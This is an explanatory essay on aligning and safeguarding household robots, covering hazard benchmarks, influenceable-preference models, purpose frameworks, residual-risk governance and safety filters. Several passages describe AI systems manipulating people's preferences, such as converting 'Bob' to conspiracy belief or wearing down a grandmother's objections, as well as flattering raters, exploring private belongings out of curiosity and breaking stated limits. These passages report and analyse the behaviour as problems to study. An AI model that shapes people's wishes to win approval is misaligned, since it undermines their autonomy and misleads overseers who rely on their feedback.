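A newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can identify physical danger and when to act. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based its scenes on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and on safety rules for industrial robots (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). In one scene, a three-year-old boy has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother immediately.

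The benchmark has three parts. The scores below date from September 2025, and companies have since replaced the models, so newer ones may do better.

| Part | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenes | Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| | Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct on average for the same three |
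| | Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| | Judge how severe the remaining risk is after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| 287 short generated videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 images, each with a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" | Point only to objects within the limit | Broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

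The models were better at describing danger in words than at the tasks closest to a robot's work. Their accuracy in recognising risks was 27 per cent lower with video than with text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5. Timing errors also matter, because an arm moving at one metre per second falls 50 centimetres behind if it starts half a second late, and could reach a child after they have swallowed a pill.

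A robot often needs a small, fast model on board, but smaller models generally scored lower. GPT-5 mini scored 20 per cent below GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury. Letting models reason for longer helped, particularly the smaller ones, but a robot can't always wait.

Training can improve these results. Jindal and colleagues trained a model built for robots on 200 images with limits, teaching it to list every object, check each one against the limit and only then point. Further training penalised it for pointing at a forbidden object. It then broke the limits less often than any of the major models they had tested. Its general pointing accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding violations by pointing at nothing.

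Five people judged each written scene and each video, and Jindal and colleagues removed the ones on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the cases where people want different things. A high score shows that a model's answers match judgements most people agree on, but not that the model can decide whether to let the grandmother climb a stepladder when she wants to and her daughter objects.

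ASIMOV-2.0 tests models with questions about danger, whereas *HazardArena* tests what VLAs do. It pairs safe and unsafe scenes that have the same layout and movements, so that only the meaning differs. Pouring juice into a mug and pouring bleach into it would be such a pair. Without the safe scene, a robot that was unable to pour would appear to have refused to pour the bleach. *HazardArena* reports that further training on safe tasks alone can improve a robot's skill without improving its judgement, so it also gets better at the unsafe versions.

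*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) covers more kinds of hazard, from cluttered spaces and nearby hands to malicious instructions. It tests eight VLAs on physical safety and two other models on judging whether an instruction is safe to follow. Testing these abilities separately makes it easier to see which one is missing. A household robot needs both at once, to recognise that it shouldn't hand hot tea to a toddler and to keep the cup away from the child's hands as it moves past.

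*HazardArena* tries two remedies for poor judgement. One trains the VLA on generated examples of refusing unsafe tasks. The other uses a separate vision-language model to check the scene while the robot works. Engineers can improve this checker without retraining the robot's movements, but it has to recognise danger from camera images, and the models in ASIMOV-2.0 were worse at that than at recognising it from text.

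## What if people's wishes change, or the robot sets its own goals?

The methods that infer people's wishes from routes, pushes and comparisons mostly search for one fixed answer, but wishes change over ten years in a home. The mother who wanted quiet during the baby's nap has a schoolchild by year six, and the grandmother who used to insist on fetching her own tea may be glad of help.

Suppose the family has asked the robot every day for two years to put the good glasses on the low shelf, and then starts asking for the top shelf. If the robot gives all feedback equal weight, the new requests will take another two years to match the old ones. An engineer can shorten this by giving older feedback less weight. If each new request makes up 5 per cent of the robot's estimate, the robot changes shelves after 14 days. At 60 per cent it changes after one request, but then a single request from the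 six-year-old to put the glasses on the floor would also be enough.

No single rate of updating a robot's knowledge suits every wish. Someone's choice of shelf for an item can change in a day, but the robot should keep a ban on peanuts for an allergic child no matter how many guests offer them. A harder problem is that the robot's own behaviour can change what people want, and a better updating rate doesn't solve that.

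### When the robot changes the wish

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice would end up content, but in a way that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

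A robot could do the same by bringing the grandmother her tea. In January she wants to keep walking, and the help annoys her. If the robot brings the tea anyway, she may stop minding by July, when she can no longer manage the stairs.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a second changing quantity, θ, to the usual states, actions and rewards. θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability

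T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s and θ are the states before action a, and s′ and θ′ are the states after it. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same cup of tea might earn −1 from the grandmother in January and +1 in July. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, θ was a fixed secret that the robot had to discover. Here the robot can also push it.

Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, so the changes don't matter. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Nobody can calculate the best policy until somebody decides whether the grandmother's judgement in January or her judgement in July counts.

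Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system stops, he goes back to disliking them. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories then totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises this total over more than two steps will therefore turn Bob into a believer and keep him one.

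A system can learn to influence people's ratings without any engineer intending it, because people's reactions are part of the environment it learns in, and a policy that makes people rate more generously gets higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person gives higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, maximising ratings over a long enough period always favours the change.

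They think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to Bob's case. RECAP and LWD, which taught robots to make espresso and restock shelves, score each attempt of a few minutes separately, so they are unlikely to reward slow influence of this kind. A robot trained on a household's approval over several months would have more opportunity to gain approval through such influence.

### Whose judgement should count?

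Recording what people want at the start and ignoring later changes can fail as a defence. If the system records Bob's wishes when he is already a believer, it will keep him one, even if he somehow recovers and asks it to stop. Asking him again every year may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same.

Pursuing a fixed objective can also lead people to stop wanting it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He then dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the Derek who set the objective would have approved.

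The paper compares eight rules for scoring a system when people's wishes can change. The middle column below applies each rule to the grandmother's tea.

| Whose judgement counts | What the robot might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Bring tea until she stops objecting | Influence pays |
| Hers at the end | The same, however long she objects | Earlier objections count for nothing |
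| Hers at the start | Refuse to bring tea after she breaks a hip | Old wishes become permanent |
| Hers as it would have developed without the robot | Bring tea once age would have made her want it | No credit for helping her develop better wishes |
| Hers at each moment, with a ban on altering how her wishes develop | Perhaps never bring tea | Often permits only inaction |
| Hers at the next moment only | Add a biscuit to every cup | Ignores later costs |
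| One version that designers consider correct | Follow a doctor's idea of how she should live | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, each with a veto | Bring tea only if no version would object | Often permits only inaction |

The biscuit is a household version of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the viewer's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods. But longer periods also made it worthwhile to convert Bob, so no planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

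The rule that counts only the final judgement resembles the usual way of training chatbots, where people compare finished answers. On this reading, a chatbot flatters because flattery leads the person to rate the answer more highly afterwards. A robot trained on people's choices between recordings could have a similar incentive to make a chore look good on video.

Carroll and colleagues devised the veto rule themselves. A policy π passes if, for every θ the person could reach,

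EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the total reward expected when that version of the person does the judging. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, only inaction passes. A household robot may fare better, since many chores don't set people against their later selves. Every version of the grandmother would presumably like the laundry basket off the stairs.

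However, the rule depends on what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. A robot that freezes while carrying a hot pan isn't neutral, and neither is one that stops helping a woman who has come to rely on it.

A better formula probably won't solve this problem, because a good influence can produce the same ratings as a bad one. A patient may hate her first physiotherapy session, value every later one and be grateful that somebody insisted. Her ratings could match Bob's exactly, but most people would still approve of the physiotherapist and object to the conspiracy theories. They judge by how the change came about and whether it was good for the person, which the ratings don't show.

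Toy examples show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even without uncertainty about people's wishes. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

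### Several people, one robot

Conflicts between people resemble conflicts between one person's earlier and later selves, except that the people are all present at the same time. Suppose the robot could vacuum at two in the afternoon. The mother rates this +3, the father +2, and the grandmother, who naps then, −4. A robot that adds up the ratings would vacuum, because the total is +1. It would also vacuum if it followed a majority vote, but not if each person had a veto.

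Adding up people's scores also assumes that everyone's points are worth the same. If the grandmother works out how the robot decides, she can exaggerate, rate the noise −40, and get her way every time.

A learning robot may never face this choice openly, because the people who give it more feedback have more influence over what it learns. If the grandmother is home all day and corrects the robot 20 times, while the parents correct it 5 times each, a robot that learns equally from every correction takes two-thirds of its lessons from her, even though nobody in the family decided she should have that much influence. Weighting people equally would correct this imbalance, but the family would then have to decide whether to include the toddler and a weekly cleaner.

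The robot might also gain approval by wearing down whoever objects. If the grandmother gives up her nap because of the noise, all three ratings become positive and the conflict seems resolved. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to groups by treating the changing reward functions as the group's combined preferences, but someone would still have to choose how to combine them.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that changes in values and the combination of different people's values are both recurring topics in alignment research. They reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, from a search that ran to November 2023. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems that includes balancing different groups' conflicting demands. One person sorted all the passages into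 themes, so another reader might have divided the field differently. Still, the definition suits a household better than a one-off match between a robot's reward and its owner's, because the family will have to keep renegotiating what the robot should do.

### Robots that choose what to learn

In the cases so far, somebody has asked the robot for something, but an open-ended learner also practises without being asked. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) rank robots by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest level, a robot finds its own way to do an assigned task. At the next, it also chooses sub-goals within the task. At the top, an open-ended learner has only the general assignment of learning as much as it can.

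Van Lier and colleagues concede that this highest level is far from what customers currently need, since engineers develop most robots for a specific purpose. They still expect the techniques to be useful, because a robot that practises on its own may acquire skills nobody anticipated. This matters most when the task is vague or the surroundings are unfamiliar.

Baldassarre and colleagues' warnings about personal bags and forbidden rooms follow from how such a robot earns rewards. A common reward for novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has encountered something. A kitchen drawer that it has opened 400 times is worth 0.05 points, while a visitor's handbag, opened for the first time, is worth 1 point, twenty times as much. A locked study is a greater problem, because the family's ban keeps n low and the room will still offer the full reward if somebody leaves the door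 open.

Rewards for surprise have a similar effect. The robot's model accurately predicts that a vase on a table will stay there, so watching it brings little reward. The model is much worse at predicting where the pieces will go if the vase falls, so a fall brings more. With rewards for growing competence, a robot that has mastered folding towels gets almost no reward for folding another, but it may get a good deal for its first attempt at throwing eggs from hand to hand.

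Unguided curiosity is also inefficient. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a robot that explores everything interesting gains shallow knowledge of many skills, which is of little use for any particular job. Directing the robot's curiosity therefore helps its owner both protect belongings, such as a handbag, and get chores done, such as folding towels.

### Purposes, desires and goals

Baldassarre and colleagues propose to direct the robot with purposes. A purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, stated without referring to a particular place. Their framework has three levels, and sorting fruit is an example of how they connect.

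The top level is the human's purpose, in this case to have fruit sorted into different containers. The middle level consists of objectives stored in the robot, which the framework calls desires. Designers build in some of them, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged and not hurting people. The robot learns the others, called missions, which should correspond to people's purposes. The bottom level consists of goals, the specific arrangements that would satisfy a desire in a particular place. In one kitchen, the robot might detect two apples, two pears and two containers, and form the goal of having the apples in one container and the pears in the other. The same mission would produce a different goal in a house with lemons, limes and a carrier bag.

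Baldassarre and colleagues describe a purpose mathematically, starting with the features of a situation that matter to the person. For the purpose "some apples in a basket on the table", they use the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function gives each combination a value, for example between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of apples and falls with the distance. The purpose is the set of combinations whose utility isn't zero, with negative values for things to avoid. Each point in the robot's mission gets its utility from the matching point in the person's purpose.

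The alignment problem is how to match the mission to the purpose. A designer can build the purpose in, or the robot can infer it from examples of success. If someone shows the robot only red apples and green pears, it may learn to sort by colour and then put a green apple with the pears. A third option is to state both the purpose and the mission in words. The sentences then match exactly, but the person and the robot may still differ on whether a tomato counts as fruit.

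The grounding problem is how to turn a correct mission into the right goal in a given room. The robot has to recognise the fruit and the containers, then work out an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. Even a robot that has learned exactly what sorting means could mistake the visitor's open handbag for a container.

A robot succeeds in a weak sense if it can reliably achieve at least one arrangement that fulfils the user's purpose, and in a stronger sense if it can achieve all of them, so that the user can choose among them later. The two apples and two pears can be arranged in two ways, with the apples in the left or the right container. A robot that manages the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent may satisfy an owner who doesn't mind which, but its average competence across the two is 70 per cent.

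The latest version of the framework adds the problems of competence, which means acquiring the skill to achieve goals, and arbitration, which means choosing between competing purposes. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a safety need could rank strictly above a mission, so that the robot satisfies the need before cleaning the house. A less strict option is to choose between desires at random, with better odds for the more important ones. Under the choice rule used earlier to model people's decisions, the robot would choose the washing-up over a safety need that is 2 points ahead 12 per cent of the time. Random choice may be acceptable between dusting and laundry, but the limit on hurting people needs the strict ranking.

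### What purposes do to exploration

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with hypothetical scenarios, not experiments on a physical robot. In one, a new robot explores two simple grid worlds, each with a person and a battery charger. It has a social need, which gives it 1 point when a person smiles at it, and an energy need, which gives it more the emptier the battery is when the robot reaches the charger. After eight trials, it has learned that people smile by day and sleep at night.

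The user then gives the robot the purpose of visiting people during the day. A daytime visit now earns 2 points, one for the smile and one for the mission. But the robot still visits people while they are asleep, because the new purpose encourages daytime visits without discouraging visits at other times. The user adds two more purposes, to recharge at night and not to visit people at night, with a penalty of 10 points for breaking the second. A trial in which the robot recharges and also wakes somebody now scores −9.

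People would probably instruct such a robot this way, by watching what it does and adding the rule they forgot. This works for interrupted sleep, where the first mistake does little harm, but the first mistake with a vase or a toddler may do much more. The −10 is also only a penalty within the reward, not a separate limit, so enough points elsewhere could outweigh it.

Purposes can also guide what the robot practises. A robot with a mission about fruit can turn its cameras towards fruit and containers, and it has more reason to practise picking up pears than opening drawers. This leaves less time for exploring handbags but doesn't forbid it. To forbid it, the designer or user must give the robot an avoidance purpose, such as staying out of private places. The robot then faces the grounding problem again, because it must recognise which rooms and bags are private in a house it has never seen.

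The formal work includes proofs of the conditions under which a robot's desires and goals match people's purposes. Designers can use these proofs to see what has to match, but the proofs can't ensure that a robot with a camera and a learned mission will achieve that match in a real kitchen. The European Union project PILLAR-Robots set out to build the missing parts. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project plans to develop algorithms for acquiring purposes and to build demonstrators at technology readiness level 5, which means testing in a realistic environment. Evidence for the framework will have to come from how the demonstrators behave.

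### Why settle for acceptable misalignment?

*Acceptable Misalignment* comes from the same project, and Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci worked on both it and the purpose framework. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully align a robot that learns things its designers didn't foresee. Drawing on Gabriel and on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they give four reasons:

- Somebody has to choose the values, and not everyone affected can take part.
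- A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. "Be helpful" doesn't tell the robot whether to bring the grandmother's tea, and adding "respect independence" gives it two answers.
- People's values genuinely change.
- Engineers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

They conclude that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. The four reasons are persuasive, but they don't show how far short of full alignment a robot must fall. The gap could be much smaller for a robot that only folds towels than for one that runs a household.

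They also object to treating alignment as something to maximise, because a closely aligned robot can still behave unacceptably. For example, a robot might agree with a family about 999 decisions in 1,000 but disagree about whether to leave a toddler alone in the bath.

They compare the task with building a playground. No design prevents every fall, so builders limit the height, soften the ground and remove sharp edges. The potential for harm that remains after such safety measures is called residual risk. The term comes from risk management and appears in both American guidance and European law on AI. Van Lier and colleagues add three conditions for tolerating this risk.

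The risk must be limited, taking into account its probability and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Frequent errors such as putting socks in the wrong drawer may be acceptable, while scalding a child may be unacceptable even if it happens very rarely. Small risks can also add up to a serious effect on society.

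The risk a robot poses must be justified, and whether it is depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. A robot's popularity isn't enough to justify the risk, because people may accept a technology when they lack information or a realistic alternative. If a son buys a robot to look after his mother, his consent doesn't justify a risk that falls mainly on her.

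Finally, the assessment must stay open to revision. Children have begun to burn themselves on playground equipment as temperatures rise, so equipment that was once acceptable may no longer be. In a home, a new baby could suddenly change the assessment.

### Four stages on the way to a home

Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots gradually, as a social experiment that people can adjust or stop. They describe four stages.

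1. In system alignment, engineers test whether the robot works reliably and make its appearance match its abilities. Eyes that can't see are a fault, because they mislead people about what the robot notices.
2. In context alignment, a group of specialists, regulators and other stakeholders lists what could go wrong in a particular setting and judges each risk. The group can accept the robot, reject it or set conditions, such as adapting the building or sending the robot back for more work.
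3. In normative alignment, the robot learns inside an organisation, such as a museum or hospital, where several people can supervise it and its area can grow step by step. The staff and other stakeholders phase out unwanted behaviour, which produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that the robot may learn.
4. In individual alignment, the robot enters a home and adapts to its user within that envelope. Some robots might require a licence, as some exotic pets do, and a monitoring team could remove one that malfunctions.

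The comparison with pets supports the whole approach. Animals don't share human values, but people live with them because they know roughly what each kind can and can't do. Van Lier and colleagues want people to know the same about robots, even when they can't predict exactly what a robot will do.

The comparison with dogs is weaker for a robot that learns all its life. A dog's abilities stay within limits that people have known for thousands of years, whereas a software update can give every robot in a fleet a new ability overnight. The authorized envelope is meant to limit such changes, but to enforce it, engineers must express "nothing that harms or inconveniences others" as a constraint on learning, which is the fourth obstacle to full alignment. An envelope developed in a museum may also be unsuitable for a home. Museum staff can decide how close the robot may come to a visitor, but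 they have no experience of it helping someone out of the bath.

### Who decides what is justified?

If people can't agree on who should choose a robot's values, they may also disagree on who should decide that a risk is justified. The plan gives this decision to an expert group and later to an organisation's stakeholders, but someone has to appoint the experts and decide who counts as a stakeholder. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages.

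They could reply that the question is now narrower. Choosing values for a general-purpose robot means deciding what it should do in every situation, including ones nobody has imagined. A hospital committee only has to decide whether one robot may carry trays on one ward, and it has a list of possible accidents to consider. People who disagree about the value of independence can still agree that a robot shouldn't carry soup past a patient with poor balance. The committee can also reverse its decision next month, and the arrangement doesn't depend on a machine being able to reason about morality.

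This reply works fairly well for a hospital, which has staff, procedures and somebody to complain to. It works less well in a home, where the person most at risk may have the least say. It doesn't help at all with irreversible harm, because a committee that revises its judgement still can't undo an injury. Acceptable misalignment therefore makes the question of authority easier to handle without answering it. When the risk falls on people who can't speak up for themselves, the decision needs to involve someone outside the household.

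Improving alignment is still worthwhile because it reduces risk, and Van Lier and colleagues require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible before asking anyone to tolerate the rest. If 100,000 robots each do ten chores a day and one chore in a million ends in a harmful misunderstanding, someone is hurt about once a day. If the robots understood people well enough to make these misunderstandings ten times rarer, someone would be hurt about once every ten days. Better alignment is also needed to make robots useful, since a harmless robot can still iron the wrong shirts.

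Better alignment also matters because people's standards can drift as they get used to living with a robot. If the grandmother no longer walks to the kitchen and no longer minds, reviewers assessing the risks may find fewer complaints and treat this as progress, even though the robot has changed the person whose opinion they rely on. Reviewers could also ask similar families without a robot the same questions every year. Comparing the two groups would help them estimate how much the robot had changed what people were willing to accept.

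## How can a robot practise without causing harm?

A robot that keeps learning has to try movements whose results it can't fully predict, whether it is adapting to a new gripper or to a grandmother who now walks with a frame. Engineers limit the harm in four main ways. They can reduce the robot's reward when it causes harm, set a limit on harm during training, allow only trials that a statistical model predicts will be safe, or put a separate check between the policy and the motors. Each method offers stronger guarantees than the one before it, but requires engineers to know more about the robot and its surroundings.

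### Putting a price on harm

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it does damage. If the robot loses 20 points for a bump but gains 30 by hurrying, the penalty is too small to deter it. With too large a penalty, it may learn to stay on its charger. The right penalty depends on how much the robot can gain by taking risks, which changes as it gets better at its work.

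Constrained policy optimisation replaces the engineer's guess with an automatic adjustment. The engineer sets a limit d on average harm, and the training program looks for the price that keeps the robot within it. The most common version maximises

V(π) − λ × (C(π) − d),

where V(π) and C(π) are again the policy's average reward and average cost, and λ is the price of one unit of harm. After each batch of attempts, the program raises λ if the cost was above the limit. If the cost was below it, the program lowers λ, though never below zero. With λ at 20, the hurrying robot keeps bumping into people, so the price climbs past 30 and hurrying stops paying. An algorithm that is itself called Constrained Policy Optimization works without a price. It changes the policy in small steps and estimates before each one whether the new policy would exceed the limit.

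In both versions, the robot still learns what is harmful by doing it. The penalty rises only after too many bumps, and the estimates rely on earlier attempts that included bumps. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges that its adjustable penalty doesn't ensure safety during learning, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

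### Limits for a vision-language-action model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA with an adjustable penalty for unsafe events. Their simulated robot had to find an object somewhere in a house, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both. The houses came from a collection of 150,000 layouts, and the researchers made sure they contained hazards. The robot could get stuck in a corner, hit something that it had seen a moment earlier but could no longer see, or knock over fragile things next to its target. It could also tip a knife off the edge of a table or touch a hot stove. Each unsafe event counted as 1.

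The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the average number of unsafe events per attempt.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty for unsafe events | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Limit with an adjustable price | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

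Across the three tasks, the limit removed 84 per cent of the unsafe events without reducing success. The fixed penalty made the robot safer in two tasks but less successful in both, and it didn't help with picking things up. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, but none that kept the robot within the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable penalty.

The limit was generous. Zhang and colleagues set it at a fifth of the harm done by a robot trained only to complete its task, or about 2.3 unsafe events per search when the task was finding objects. A household would be unlikely to choose its limit this way. In the hardest task, the robot still averaged about eight unsafe events per attempt, although the count includes a new event for every step that a robot keeps pushing against a door.

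Practising among hazards made the robot safer. It caused 1.9 unsafe events per search, compared with 5.0 when it was trained with the same limit in plain single rooms. Training with the limit also changed how the robot failed. In practically impossible tasks, it tended to explore for a while and then stop, so it averaged 2.2 unsafe events, while the robot trained only on its task averaged 71.7.

All these figures come from simulation. The researchers also ran the picking-up policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in the simulator, but they provide only videos and no counts. A separate program converted that robot's camera images into object positions, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how a policy that works directly from images would perform.

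*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the conventional simulator with a video world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would see after each action. The VLA practises in these predicted scenes, where collisions do no damage, and training uses the predicted risk of collision as the cost. Developers don't have to build every hazard by hand, but the robot learns to avoid only the collisions that the world model predicts.

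### Trying only what looks safe

A robot can learn some things only on the real machine, such as how fast it can carry a full cup of tea. SafeOpt, a method Sui and others introduced in 2015, limits the danger of each trial by starting from a setting known to be safe and expanding outwards.

Suppose the robot measures, after each trip, how many millimetres the tea stayed below the rim. A result below zero would mean a spill. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating untried settings from tried ones, gives a best guess μ(x) for every speed x, along with its uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near speeds the robot has tried and grows further away. SafeOpt allows a trial only if

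μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0,

where β sets the level of caution and is often about 2. The robot starts at 0.3 metres per second, which an engineer knows to be safe. For 0.4 the best guess is 14 millimetres with an uncertainty of 3, which leaves 8, so the robot may try it. For 0.6 the guess is 8 with an uncertainty of 5, which gives −2, so it may not. After trips at 0.4 and 0.5, the guess for 0.6 might be 7 with an uncertainty of only 2. That leaves 3, and the robot can now go faster. Among the permitted speeds, SafeOpt picks an uncertain one that could turn out to be the best or could show that still higher speeds are safe.

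Constrained training limits harm on average, and often only by the end of training, whereas SafeOpt makes every trial safe with high probability. Gu and colleagues report that its developers tested it on film recommendations and on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, where a bad trial could hurt a patient.

The method needs at least one safe setting to start from. It treats each trial as separate, so it can't handle a long chore in which an early movement makes a later one dangerous. Its estimates assume that similar settings have similar results, which can fail when, for example, tea starts to slosh violently at one particular speed. It suits a robot with a few numbers to tune, not a VLA with billions of weights.

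### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks each action just before the motors carry it out, regardless of how the policy learns, so the robot can practise even with a bad policy.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a person who is standing still. If it can brake at b metres per second squared, stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b). The space that would be left after an emergency stop is

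h = distance − v²/(2b).

At a distance of 1 metre, with b equal to 2, the robot may move at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed, it would stop just short of the person, so h is zero. At 1 metre per second, h is 0.75 metres.

Engineers call a function like h a control barrier function. It is positive in states where the robot has room to spare, zero at the edge of safety, and negative beyond it. The filter accepts an action a in state s only if it meets the barrier condition,

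ḣ(s, a) ≥ −αh(s),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. In words, the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 0.75 metres may shrink by at most 0.75 metres per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. A margin that starts out positive therefore never becomes negative.

If the policy's action fails this test, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes:

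minimise ‖a − π(s)‖² subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −αh(s).

The filter changes the learned action as little as safety allows. For the robot at 1 metre and 1 metre per second, the condition requires braking at 0.5 metres per second squared or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration, the filter brakes at 0.5 rather than the emergency rate of 2. If the policy is already braking at 1, the filter does not change the action. An acceptable action always exists in this example, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap to the person, so h stays constant.

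The hard part is finding h. It is easy to write down for a robot that drives in a straight line but not for an arm that swings a pan over a crowded table. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes it instead. An engineer supplies only a function ℓ(s), which measures how far the present state is from failure, such as the distance to the person. A program then solves

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

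where s′ is the state after the robot's next action and the maximum is over all the actions it could take. V(s) is the worst margin the robot will ever reach if it does its best from now on. At 1 metre from the person and 3 metres per second, ℓ is 1 and nothing has gone wrong yet. But stopping takes 2.25 metres, so V is −1.25 and a collision is already unavoidable. In this simple case V is the same as h.

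Filters built on reachability often use a blunter rule, following the policy while V is above zero and otherwise taking whatever action raises V most. Gu and colleagues call this action replacement, as opposed to the projection used with barrier functions. They also describe a third option, action masking, which lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

The exact calculation becomes impossible as the number of quantities grows. If a program stores V for 100 values of each quantity, a robot moving in a straight line, described by its position and speed, requires 10,000 entries. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would require 10²⁸ entries.

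### When the brakes change

A filter's guarantee depends on how accurately it models the robot. Suppose the family loads the robot with bottles, and the extra weight halves its maximum deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. It now needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the safe speed at 1 metre from a person falls to 1.4 metres per second. A filter that keeps the old model still accepts 2 metres per second at that distance, because that speed was safe for the unloaded robot. Even with full braking from there, the loaded robot will reach the person at about 1.4 metres per second.

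Engineers could always assume the weaker brakes. The robot would then have to approach people about 30 per cent more slowly even when it carried nothing, and a heavier load than the engineers had planned for would still cause an accident.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter whose model also learns. The model combines known equations for the robot's motion with an unknown disturbance, which covers everything the equations leave out. The filter assumes that the disturbance stays within a certain band and always guards against the most dangerous disturbance in that band. Widening the band makes it more likely to contain the true disturbance, which the safety guarantee requires, but leaves the robot less room to practise.

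To set the band, a program compares the measured acceleration with the predicted one at each moment. A Gaussian process turns the differences into a band for every state, wide enough to contain the true disturbance with 95 per cent probability. The program then recalculates V, which can take seconds or minutes. New measurements might contradict the band in that time, so a faster check runs between updates of V. It uses the latest measurements to update the probability that the disturbance at the robot's current state is inside the band. The policy stays in control only while V is positive and this probability is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise the filter takes the safest known action.

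For the robot with the bottles, the filter would command braking of 2 and measure only 1. If the band allowed an error of 0.3, confidence in the model would drop sharply and the filter would take over early. But the robot has to brake to detect the error, and if its first hard stop with the new load is in front of a person, the warning comes too late. It would therefore make sense for the robot to test its brakes in an empty hall each time it picks up something heavy.

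Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors), which learned to follow a changing target height indoors. The filter had to keep them off the floor and below a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

In the first flight, the quadrotor began in mid-air with every number in its learned controller set to zero, so it immediately fell. The filter commanded full thrust and caught it just above the floor, where it hovered for a while as the controller failed to take over. After about 40 seconds it climbed, and after 60 it was roughly following a target that switched between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor. It never crashed, but the filter used a fixed, cautious band of 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, so this flight tested the basic override and not the learned model.

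The quadrotor learned the band during the second flight. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe region that was too large. As the quadrotor approached the floor, the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the new band, and the confidence check repeatedly kept it from descending. An update based on 20 seconds of data corrected the mistake, and the quadrotor resumed following its target with more freedom than it had at the start.

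In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor, creating a disturbance the model didn't include. With the confidence check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. Without the check, it hit the floor several times, even though the rest of the filter was working.

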